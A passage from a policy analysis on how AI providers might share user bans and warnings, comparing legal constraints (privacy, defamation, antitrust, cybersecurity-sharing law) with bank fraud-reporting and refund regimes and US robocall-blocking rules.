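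A provider could restrict an account's risky features while it reviews another provider's warning, which would be nearly as fast as a ban. It would also need to know if the user successfully appealed the original ban. If bans had been shared automatically, news of each of Anthropic's 42,000 reversals in those six months would have had to reach every company that had copied the ban.

### Privacy and defamation

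American privacy law could make it harder for one company to check another's judgment about a user. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a provider that feared a shooting could send the conversation to the police, but generally couldn't send it to another company, such as Discord, without the user's consent. The Act doesn't stop the provider from sharing the user's name or email address, so the other company could learn whom the provider distrusts without seeing the conversation it needs to judge whether the provider is right. State privacy laws and the provider's own promises to its users may restrict sharing further.

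The Act's exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property might let it share the prompts from a distillation campaign.

In the EU, a hashed email address is normally still personal data for a company that can match it to a user. Preventing fraud is a legitimate reason to use personal data under the GDPR, but the company must show that sharing is necessary and that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. The rules are stricter for data about criminal offences, which might include a note that someone was banned for planning a murder. A company that receives personal data from another source must usually tell the person within a month, unless doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data.

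Automatic blocklists would also raise problems under EU rules on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision about a person if lenders rely heavily on it. If one provider's software flagged a user and four other providers closed the person's accounts because of the flag, the first provider might be responsible for an automated decision that affected the person at all five.

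Canada's federal privacy law lets a company give personal information to another organisation without consent if this is reasonable for investigating a crime or a breach of an agreement and asking for consent would compromise the investigation. This exception gives providers a stronger basis for sharing a warning that leads to a review than for sharing a list of people to refuse.

A provider that wrongly tells another company that someone is a fraudster could also face a defamation claim. Many American states protect statements made in good faith between businesses with a shared interest, but a company can lose this protection by being reckless about the truth or telling more people than necessary. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 jury award against a credit agency that had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor was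 bankrupt. A provider would be safer saying that it closed an account on a certain date under its fraud policy than calling the user a criminal.

### Joint refusals to deal

Competition law limits what companies may agree to do with the information. American courts have long distinguished between telling competitors about a customer and agreeing with them to refuse that customer. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement companies warned one another about contractors obtaining more cement than they were entitled to. The Supreme Court found it lawful to exchange information to prevent fraud. It also allowed the companies to exchange lists of customers behind on payments, since each company still made its own decisions about credit.

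Acting together is riskier. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wires to a Texas securities dealer, without telling him why or hearing his side. The Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law. It later clarified that a joint exclusion isn't unlawful merely because there was no hearing, and that courts should be readiest to condemn a joint exclusion when the group has market power. The leading AI providers might well have that power. Lantern's rule therefore protects companies as well as users, because a company that reviews each case separately can show that it made its own decision.

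European law reaches a similar result. In a 2006 case about a Spanish credit register, the Court of Justice said that lenders could generally share borrowers' credit records if the market was not highly concentrated and certain other conditions were met. A few large AI providers would find the condition on market concentration harder to meet than thousands of lenders would.

Uncertainty about these rules may discourage lawful sharing too. Just Security reports that companies' lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact researchers at other companies, and that US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. The article's writers had proposed legislation on the subject, so they have some reason to emphasize the legal obstacle over ordinary rivalry between companies, but Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance.

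The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would give companies a defence against antitrust claims when they share information about certain AI security risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bill doesn't cover ordinary fraud or a threat to shoot people. To use the defence, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and had essentially no other purpose.

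The bill's protection for sharing information doesn't extend to boycotts. A separate clause would let companies agree to limit the "use" of AI to reduce one of the listed risks, if they first notified the Justice Department. A group of providers might argue that this clause allows them to jointly refuse to serve a suspected distiller. The sponsors' summary says that boycotts would remain illegal, so a court might reject that argument.

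### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The strongest protection already in American law covers "cyber threat indicators", a narrow type of information that includes the internet addresses and software used in an attack. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving these indicators in accordance with the Act, and the exchange is exempt from antitrust law. Before sharing them, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 6, Domestic Security*.

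A provider that bans someone for writing malicious software could probably use the 2015 Act to share the software's hash and the addresses it contacts. The provider probably couldn't use the Act to warn others about a violent user or a romance scammer, because neither is attacking a computer system. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section, the Act doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. The July bill's exclusions don't include customer lists, so it might allow providers to exchange lists of accounts involved in distillation. Sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary, and a company isn't liable for choosing not to take part.

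In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. It first expired in September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Thirty-five business groups want a ten-year extension, which the House included in its annual defence bill but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul has refused to support a long renewal without new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. On 8 December the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the Act again, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

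Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains that a lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but the Act no longer protects new exchanges. Information that companies shared earlier remains protected. Repeated lapses make it hard to build a system that depends on the Act, since the companies' lawyers may have to shut it down every few months.

Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from the same four countries, Johnson reported in October (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, which is difficult because distillation also has legitimate uses. NIST would also bring companies and governments together to develop standards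 for using AI in cyber defence. Johnson describes no new legal protection for providers that exchange information about users. But NIST's director could designate people or organisations as "entities of concern", which could give providers an official list of names. The standards would not, however, oblige anyone to refuse service to those listed.

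## What happened when banks were made responsible for fraud?

For decades, banks have had to look for crime among their customers, and they have more of the powers needed to do it than AI providers have. Their experience shows what happens when companies must report suspected crime, as in the United States, or pay for fraud, as in Britain.

### The American duty to report

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect money laundering or another crime. According to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives the reports, a bank must also report a transaction that is out of character for the customer if it knows of no reasonable explanation, even when it has no particular crime in mind. The duty doesn't require the bank to stop the payment or close the account.

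A safe harbour protects the bank if the customer sues over a report, though courts disagree about whether it covers a report made in bad faith. The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed a report. Deliberately breaking this ban on "tipping off" is a crime, and the ban has no end date, even if the customer is innocent.

Banks already face the one-sided penalties that Diab fears for AI companies. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal year 2025, nearly all on TD Bank for failures in monitoring and reporting. No bank faces a comparable fine for reporting a harmless customer.

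Financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs that year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. FinCEN publishes the share of investigations that have a report connected with them, but not the share of SARs that investigators used. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, 88.6% of new cases had at least one bank report on the main subject, counting routine reports of large cash transactions, but only about one case in ten began with a SAR. With so many reports on file, most financial suspects will have one, even if most reports never help anyone.

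By a rough calculation from FinCEN's figures, about 20,000 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's total, named someone under investigation in the five FBI programmes it lists. The share of useful reports must be higher, because this leaves out every other agency and a report may help years later. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of reports. That figure misses reports that an investigator reads without contacting the bank. Police clearly value the database, which they and other authorised users searched almost 64 million times in 2025. But a bank can't tell from these figures which of its reports were worth filing.

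Banks may also share suspicions with each other. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, protects financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorism, provided they first register with FinCEN. FinCEN's guidance extends this protection to information about the proceeds of fraud. A bank may use what it learns to decide whether to open or keep an account, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's agreement doesn't list refusing a customer among its purposes.

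A safe harbour evidently doesn't make every firm want to share information. More than 7,200 institutions had registered for 314(b) by fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned it in a suspicious activity report (SAR). The number of SARs that referred to 314(b) rose from 48,223 in 2024, by FinCEN's count, to more than 65,480, but that was still only 1.4% of all SARs. The real use is probably greater, because some sharing never leads to a report.

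The latest proposed reform would change little of this. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate their anti-money-laundering work on higher-risk activity. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), the proposal accepts that banks can't detect and report every illicit transaction, and sets a 12-month target for implementing a final rule. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, points out that the proposal wouldn't revise the SAR requirements, improve section 314(b) or make the police explain how they use reports. Regulators made a smaller change in October 2025, confirming that a bank need not document a decision not to file a SAR. This saves work but leaves less evidence of how banks decide what to report.

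### Britain makes banks pay, then lets them wait

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster posing as a police officer, a seller or a lover persuades the victim to transfer money. Because the customer approved the transfer, banks long treated the loss as the customer's own. From 2019 many large British banks followed a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 the code's members repaid 68% of the money their customers lost, while most firms outside it repaid 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned.

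On 7 October 2024 the PSR made refunds compulsory. The victim's bank must normally repay a loss within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. It may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who was too careless, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rule does not cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The bank that received the money then pays half. This part of the British rule most resembles a duty on an AI provider, because the receiving bank serves the wrongdoer, or the "mule" who lends the wrongdoer an account. The victim is usually not its customer. Before the rule, receiving banks generally paid nothing.

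A bank that must pay for a fraudulent transfer needs time to stop it, and British law had given banks only until the end of the next business day to complete most payments. Regulations in force since 30 October 2024 extended this to the end of the fourth business day for suspicious payments. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions. The bank needs reasonable grounds, based on facts, to suspect that someone has deceived the payer, and it isn't enough that the payment is unusual. The bank must establish these grounds by the end of the next business day, and it may use the delay only to contact the payer, the police or others who can help it decide whether to make the payment. Once it has decided, it must act without waiting for the fourth day.

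The bank must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it, also by the end of the next business day, unless telling them would be unlawful. If the delay causes a late fee or interest, the bank pays it, but it doesn't compensate a customer who misses an investment or loses a house purchase. The power doesn't apply if the bank suspects the payer of the fraud. It exists to protect the payer, so the bank has good reason to explain the delay.

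Parliament had already made it easier for banks to warn each other. Since January 2024 the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has protected certain firms from claims for breach of confidence when they share customer information to fight economic crime. A firm may ask another for information, or send a warning after it has decided to restrict or refuse a customer over concerns about economic crime. The protection doesn't cover claims under data protection law. The FCA encourages banks to exchange information about delayed payments but doesn't require it. Its draft guidance said that banks "should" share, but the FCA softened the wording after banks objected that they had no legal framework or shared system for doing so.

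### Did fraud fall?

Frontier Economics compared the first year of compulsory refunds with April to December 2023, before the PSR had finalised the rules. It collected data from 23 payment firms and interviewed banks, consumer groups and others.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to APP fraud within Britain, by date of scam | 2023 level | 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
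| Losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of all APP losses that firms repaid | 54% | 65% |
| Losses to international APP scams | £21 million in 2023 | £60 million in 2025 |
| APP losses through cryptocurrency exchanges | About £59 million in 2023 | About £153 million in 2025 |

The refund rate is much higher if it covers only claims that qualify. PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money in qualifying claims, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, by the consumer group Which?, puts the rate at 97%. The PSR's figure counts money that banks are allowed to keep back, such as the first £100 and anything over the cap, which may be why it is lower. But almost a third of the 438,300 claims made didn't qualify.

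Refund rates also still vary by bank. Frontier Economics found rates from 21% to 94% of all APP losses, though differences in record-keeping explain some of the gap. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others never refused claims for that reason. The PSR planned to consult formally on this inconsistency in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

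The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), disputes this improvement and says that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It dates each fraud by when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics uses the date the victim paid. Many claims closed in 2025 concerned older scams, so Frontier's method is the better way to judge a rule that began in October 2024. But Frontier's main estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months, and victims may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam. Investment scams, which have the largest losses, may therefore have grown without appearing in that estimate yet.

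### What the rule can't take credit for

The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and relied instead on interviews and differences between firms. Banks said in interviews that having to pay had made them spend more on prevention, and one firm outside the old code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Among the firms studied, the five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut it by more than 23%.

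The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because a bank with an unusually bad nine months will tend to improve afterwards regardless of the law, and one with unusually good months will tend to get worse. The firms that had sent the least fraud fit this pattern, since their results ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain falls of up to 94%, and the interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. It probably did reduce fraud, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

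Other changes took effect at about the same time. A service that checks whether the recipient's name matches the account expanded in October 2023 and again in October 2024. Banks gained the power to delay payments three weeks after refunds became compulsory. Frontier Economics thinks its estimate may be too low, because fraud might have risen without the rule. That is possible, but British consumers' APP losses had already fallen from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023.

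Some of the fraud also seems to have moved to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses to those scams almost tripled in two years. The estimated fall in domestic fraud exceeds the banks' added costs of £44 million to £56 million a year, which gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, and if slow frauds fell as much as quick ones, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Neither calculation includes the distress of victims or the inconvenience to customers whose legitimate payments the banks delayed.

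The prospect of a refund doesn't appear to have made people less careful or led them to invent scams, two effects that critics widely expected. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for carelessness and fewer than 1% for dishonesty, though some banks said both are hard to prove. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025, so it had little chance to change their behaviour.

There is no such evidence for the delay power, which was outside the scope of the evaluation. Frontier Economics found that eight of the 23 firms reported introducing payment holds or pauses since 2023, and one said it had "frozen more payments than we’ve ever frozen before". But firms gave no comparable figures on how often they hold payments or how many of those payments are legitimate. The FCA expects each firm to record the grounds for every delay, its length and the outcome, so a regulator could collect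 the missing figures. Until it publishes them, nobody can say whether the new power prevents much fraud.

Banks still share information about fraudsters poorly, despite the 2023 Act. One small firm said that fraudsters it blocked then turned up with accounts at other institutions, and called the problem "endless". AI providers have the same difficulty with users they ban. Banks don't share more for mostly practical reasons. A shared system is of little use until most firms join, small firms would pay more relative to what they gain, and attempts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

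Banks also complain that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. By value, about 30% of APP fraud begins on online platforms and 31% with calls or texts. The PSR has promised new data on which platforms fraudsters use, but those companies don't share the cost of refunds under the British rule.

### Australia and Singapore

Australia has tried to spread responsibility more widely. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is designed to require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. A victim could seek compensation from a company that failed to do so, but would have no automatic right to a refund.

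The Australian law gives companies the power to act against scams as well as the duty to do so. A company that has information about a suspected scam may disrupt the activity while it investigates, for example by blocking a payment or taking down an advertisement, and a safe harbour protects it from being sued. It must act in good faith and in proportion to the threat. The protection lasts at most 28 days, and the company must promptly undo the disruption if it finds no scam.

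Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since July of that year, a police officer may order a bank to restrict a person's account if the officer reasonably believes the person is about to send money to a scammer. The law is for people who still won't accept that they are being deceived after others have tried to persuade them. It is separate from the country's scheme for sharing some losses between banks and telephone companies.

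| | Britain | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The bank | The bank, telephone company or platform | The police |
| What they may do | Delay a payment | Disrupt a suspected scam | Restrict an account |
| Time limit | End of the fourth business day | 28 days | 30 days, with up to five extensions |
| What the customer is owed | Notice, reasons, and any resulting fees or interest | Prompt reversal if there was no scam | Money for living expenses on request; an appeal to the police commissioner |

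Police approval protects the bank, which only has to obey, and gives the customer a public official to hold responsible. But it is slower and reaches fewer people. Customers appeal to the head of the same police force, not to a court, which is a weak safeguard for someone who may lose control of their savings for six months.

Neither law has results to compare with Britain's. The Australian duties bind an industry only after the government designates it, and the Treasury was still consulting on the designations and detailed codes at the end of 2025. Singapore appears to have published no evaluation of its orders. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, before the framework passed. In Singapore they fell by about an eighth in the first half of 2025, before the police had the new power. Since losses were already falling, any later drop may not be due to the new laws.

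### Accounts closed without reasons

Closing the account of a customer who might cause penalties or refunds is often the cheapest way for a bank to avoid them. Suppose a restaurant deposits cash every Monday, in amounts that vary with the weekend's trade. The bank's software flags the pattern, an employee files a suspicious activity report, and the same thing happens the next month. The account earns the bank only a few hundred dollars a year and each review takes staff time, so the bank closes it. The bank is not allowed to reveal the reports, so it sends the owner a letter with almost no explanation.

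People call this "debanking", a word that covers several different complaints. Some customers say banks dropped them for their politics, some work in lawful industries that banks dislike, and automated systems flagged many others as risky. In Britain the subject became a national scandal in 2023, when the private bank Coutts closed the accounts of the politician Nigel Farage. A parliamentary committee later found that eight banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, for a wide range of reasons.

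The British government responded by giving customers a right to notice and reasons. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, a bank that ends an open-ended account must generally give 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must explain the decision specifically enough for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order a bank to put things right. The rules exempt suspected serious crime and cases where an explanation would break the law on tipping off, so a customer whom the bank wrongly suspects of fraud may still get neither notice nor reasons.

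The American response has focused on discrimination. An executive order of August 2025 directed regulators to stop discouraging banks from serving customers who might damage the banks' reputations. It also directed them to look for banks that had turned customers away because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business. The order may help a gun dealer or a political group, but it does little for the restaurant owner because it neither changed the secrecy of SARs nor gave customers a general right to an explanation.

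It is unclear how much the British refund rule has added to debanking. Banks told Frontier Economics that they had frozen more accounts, tightened checks on new customers and closed accounts they suspected of receiving stolen money. A consumer organisation described a victim with very limited mobility who depended on online banking and suffered when freezes and delays disrupted it. Frontier concluded that the risk of debanking was limited, partly because several large banks said they expected no material effect on access. Those banks had an interest in saying so, and the survey did not include people who had lost accounts.

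### The databases that follow a customer

A closed account matters much more if other banks learn of it. In Britain, many banks check the National Fraud Database, which the nonprofit Cifas runs for several hundred member organisations. Members recorded about 421,000 cases in 2024. An entry about a suspected fraudster normally stays for six years, and a person can lose their bank account, a mortgage or a job because of it.

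Cifas doesn't require a conviction for an entry, but the member making it must have reasonable grounds to believe that a fraud or financial crime took place, and evidence good enough to support a police report. Other members may not refuse someone just because of an entry and should investigate the case themselves. Lantern, the child-safety programme, has the same rule. But a busy bank with plenty of other applicants has little reason to investigate thoroughly, and a refused applicant can't easily show that it didn't.

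Mistakes often involve suspected mule accounts. A student who sells concert tickets online may receive money that a fraudster has tricked someone else into sending. To the bank, the student's account looks exactly like a mule's. The student may learn that they have been recorded as a mule only when another bank turns them down, and by then they may have lost the messages that would prove the sale.

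People can ask Cifas for a free copy of their entry. To get it corrected, they first complain to the organisation that made it. They can then ask Cifas to review the case or go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can tell a bank to remove the entry and pay compensation. Banned AI users outside Europe generally have nothing like this.

ChexSystems plays a similar role in the United States. It collects reports from banks about accounts they closed, usually because of unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud, and generally keeps them for five years. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a right to a free copy of their report every year. A bank that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so and name the company that supplied it. If the person disputes an entry, ChexSystems must normally investigate within 30 days and delete anything it can't verify. These rights can also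 fail in practice. In 2017 the federal consumer regulator fined JPMorgan Chase $4.6 million over failings in how it handled this kind of information, including poor procedures for ensuring its reports were accurate.

A customer of an American bank can therefore see and dispute the entry that other banks read, but can never see the suspicious activity report (SAR) that may have led to it.

### A payment is an event and a conversation is not

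A payment has a sender, a recipient, an amount and a time. If it was fraudulent, the victim usually finds out and complains. The bank then learns that it made a mistake, the regulator can add up the losses, and the law can require somebody to repay them. None of this is true of a conversation about violence, which may run for months with no moment at which it becomes a plan. If the provider intervenes and no attack follows, it never learns whether it prevented a murder or just misread a story.

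The British incentive therefore doesn't carry over to threats of violence, because there is no sum to refund and attacks are far too rare for a provider to learn from its losses. Victims of AI-assisted fraud do lose money, but someone who receives a convincing message from a fraudster posing as a bank can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. The receiving bank can at least be identified by the account that the stolen money went into.

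The temporary hold is more useful, provided there is a specific action to delay. An AI model that acts for a user may be about to send 10,000 emails or run a program on someone else's server, and a provider could stop that one action while it checks. In an ordinary conversation, it can only pause the account. British law also shows how to limit such a pause, with a factual threshold, a permitted purpose and a deadline. California's AB 1988 would let a pause last until a moderator reviews it. However, a British bank holds a payment to protect the customer it notifies, while a provider that pauses an account often suspects the user and so has more reason not to tell them why.

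The test banks use for filing a suspicious activity report would work badly for AI providers. A bank can ask whether a transfer is normal for a plumber or a pensioner. People often have odd conversations with chatbots, so a duty to report those with no apparent explanation would have almost no limit. American banks file millions of reports on the narrower subject of money without learning which ones helped. A law on reporting threats would need to require the police, from the start, to tell providers which reports were useful. A permanent ban on telling users they had been reported would also do harm, because it would prevent them from contesting mistaken referrals.

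The experience of Cifas and ChexSystems applies almost unchanged to AI providers, because a blocklist records people rather than events. If AI providers build one, wrongly listed users will need the same notice, reasons and outside appeal as people whose accounts a provider closes, and their entries will also need to expire. AI providers would need stronger evidence than banks do, because a bank can point to a payment that happened, while a provider may have only its own interpretation of what someone typed.

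Britain could judge its refund rule, though imperfectly, because the regulator ordered firms to provide monthly figures going back to 18 months before the rule began. Nobody collects comparable figures from AI providers, so a government that imposed a duty on them now would have no baseline for measuring its effect.

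## What happened when telephone companies were made responsible for scam calls?

Telephone companies began with less power than banks. They are common carriers, which must serve the whole public, so American law generally required them to connect every call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, long treated blocking as an unreasonable practice. In 2007, it told long-distance carriers not to block calls to rural numbers that were expensive to reach. The duty to connect calls stopped carriers from cutting off costly towns or a rival's customers, but it also meant that a carrier risked breaking the law if it blocked a caller it suspected of fraud.

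### How American carriers got the power to block

The FCC loosened the obligation in stages. In 2015 it confirmed that carriers could block robocalls (calls that are dialed by a machine or play a recorded message) for customers who asked. Rules from the FCC (2017) then let carriers block some calls without asking the customer, mainly those from numbers that couldn't be genuine because they weren't in use. The rules banned carriers from blocking emergency calls to 911 and encouraged them to set up a simple way to fix mistakes.

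In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required carriers to start authenticating callers' numbers on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2021. The Act also required the FCC to protect carriers that block calls by mistake, to give the callers they block a remedy, and to register one industry group to trace illegal calls.

The FCC (2020) created two safe harbours. One protects a carrier that blocks calls its software flags as unwanted, as long as the software takes account of caller authentication and customers can opt out. The other lets a carrier refuse traffic from another carrier that keeps passing on bad calls. The FCC soon extended the first safe harbour to blocking inside the network, according to a copy of the order from ACA International (2021), a trade body for debt collectors. Customers can't opt out of this blocking, so it can cover only calls that are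 very likely to be illegal, and people must oversee it.

### Signing calls and tracing them

The authentication system is called STIR/SHAKEN. When a customer makes a call, the originating carrier attaches a digital signature showing how much the carrier knows about the caller. Level A means the carrier knows the customer and knows they may use that number. Level B means it knows the customer but can't confirm their right to the number. Level C means it knows only where the call entered its network, which is common for calls from abroad. The recipient's carrier checks the signature. The FCC (2026) notes that signatures also help trace calls and give blocking software more information.

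An industry body, STI-GA, sets the policy on who may sign calls. Its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) says that STI-GA both dropped and added many carriers in 2025 because of government orders.

A signature shows who vouches for the number, but it doesn't show whether the caller is honest. A fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can qualify for level A. The FCC (2025) acknowledged that authentication often doesn't let people know who is calling.

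Carriers must know their customers. They have to take "affirmative, effective measures" to prevent new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, but the rule doesn't list the documents they must check. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on whether it should require specific checks, according to its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Another rule requires carriers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies passing them calls aren't sending large amounts of illegal traffic.

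The Industry Traceback Group, which the FCC has registered to trace illegal calls, starts by asking the recipient's carrier which company passed it the call. It then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the origin. Each carrier must answer within 24 hours. Someone must first recognise the call as a scam, usually from what the caller said, but the carriers can trace it without knowing what was said.

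### A register that every carrier must check

The Robocall Mitigation Database, which the FCC opened in April 2021, now holds more than 11,000 filings. In each one, a carrier describes its business and its plan for preventing illegal calls. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies in the database. When a company is removed, every other carrier must refuse its calls, except those to emergency services.

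The FCC usually removes a company in three steps. It first explains what is wrong with the filing and gives the company a chance to correct it. If the company doesn't, the FCC issues an order giving it 14 days to fix the problem or explain why it should stay. The FCC can remove the company only after that, in a final order. For wilful violations, such as filing a plan with nothing in it, the FCC skips a step and gives the company 10 days instead of 14.

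The largest removals followed a missed deadline of 26 February 2024 for carriers to update their filings. That December, the FCC ordered 2,411 companies that hadn't done so to correct their filings or explain themselves. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 companies. The removal order, *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2025), cites missing or incomplete plans, but all 185 had also appeared in at least one trace of a suspicious call, according to an FCC press release (2025). On 25 August the FCC removed another 1,203. Together, the two groups made up about 13.7% of all filings, according to *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) by TransNexus, which sells software for authenticating calls.

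Many of the removed companies then asked to come back. According to the FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026), the agency provisionally reinstated some that had tried to correct their filings, to limit disruption to their customers. By March 2026, 35 of these companies had still not finished their corrections, and the FCC gave them a final 14 days. One of the 35 was Optus Networks, part of one of Australia's largest telephone companies.

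In September another order with the same title, the FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026), removed 14 of the 35, but not Optus. Each of the 14 had received at least five notices in two and a half years. Other carriers had two business days to stop taking their calls. In its press release, the FCC (2026) named the companies and said that they had failed to correct their filings, but it didn't say that any of them had carried scam calls.

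The mass removals therefore punished companies more directly for bad paperwork than for fraud. A carrier's plan may be missing because the carrier doesn't care who uses its network, or because nobody there read the FCC's emails. The first 185 companies were better targets because the FCC had evidence linking them to suspicious calls.

A removed company can't file again until two of the FCC's bureaus agree. This can take a year or more, according to Mondaq's *All Robocall Mitigation Database Filers Must Recertify Their Submissions* (2026), a law-firm advisory. Meanwhile the company's customers can't reach people on other networks, whatever they use their phones for. In July 2026 the FCC proposed requiring removed companies to warn their customers, so that the customers can find another carrier.

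The FCC also excludes companies for reasons other than bad filings. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, to prevent scam calls and espionage, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026).

### Companies that return under new names

The owners of a removed company can avoid the wait by starting another one. In 2023 the FCC found that One Owl Telecom had the same staff, internet addresses and customers as two companies the FCC had already ordered to stop. The FCC also suspects that some people submit "dummy" filings for companies that don't yet operate, so that a removed carrier can take one over and quickly resume its calls. It gives no figure for how often either happens.

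In its July proposal, the FCC asks whether to require new companies to provide a bank's letter of credit, which would be hard to obtain repeatedly, and whether to bar owners and managers as well as companies. It also suggests using software to check new filings against removed ones for shared addresses, phone numbers or directors. The FCC recognises that these checks could delay honest companies that share an office or have similar names. AI providers face the same problem when they try to match a banned user to a new account, although telephone companies at least have to file their business details.

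The FCC is also reconsidering whether to remove carriers that "knew or should have known" they were carrying illegal calls. It rejected that standard in 2023 as unrealistic and likely to disrupt the market. Under this standard, a carrier might refuse small or unfamiliar companies as a precaution.

### When a carrier blocks the wrong call

A business whose calls stop connecting may not know why. When a carrier's software blocks a call, the carrier must therefore immediately send back a code so that the caller's equipment can tell a blocked call from a busy line. Fraudsters can also use the code to learn when to change numbers, but the FCC evidently thought that honest callers' need to know was more important.

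A blocked caller can then complain to a contact point that every blocking carrier must provide. The carrier can't charge for this and must give an update on the dispute within 24 hours (FCC, 2025). The intended recipient can ask their carrier for a list of the calls it has blocked. But the carrier decides the dispute itself, so a caller who disagrees can do little except complain to the FCC.

These rights don't apply when a carrier labels a call instead of blocking it. The order that created several of them has a section headed "No Redress Requirements for Labeling". A call marked as a likely scam still rings, but few people will answer it. For a pharmacy trying to reach a patient, this is nearly as bad as being blocked. AI users are in a similar position when a provider restricts their accounts without telling them.

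### Did scam calls fall?

The best-known estimates come from YouMail, a company whose app blocks robocalls. It counted 58.5 billion robocalls in the United States in 2019, the year Congress passed the TRACED Act, and 52.5 billion in 2025. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that the annual total stayed between about 50 billion and 55 billion for five years. It then fell to 48.7 billion in the year to July 2026, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026).

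The monthly figures make it hard to credit the mass removals.

| Month | Robocalls | Context |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 5 billion | Peak for the year |
| August 2025 | Falling | FCC removes 1,388 companies |
| October 2025 | Just under 3.8 billion | Lowest since December 2023 |
| December 2025 | 4.1 billion | Many removed companies have asked to return |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | Highest in a year |

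YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) shows that robocall volume had already been falling for months when the FCC acted. It fell for two more months and then rose by 15%, although most of the orders presumably remained in force. The removals may have contributed to the decline in September and October, or limited the later rise, but we can't tell from these totals. The totals also include calls that people want, such as appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scam calls made up about half of the total in July 2026 and were growing faster than the total.

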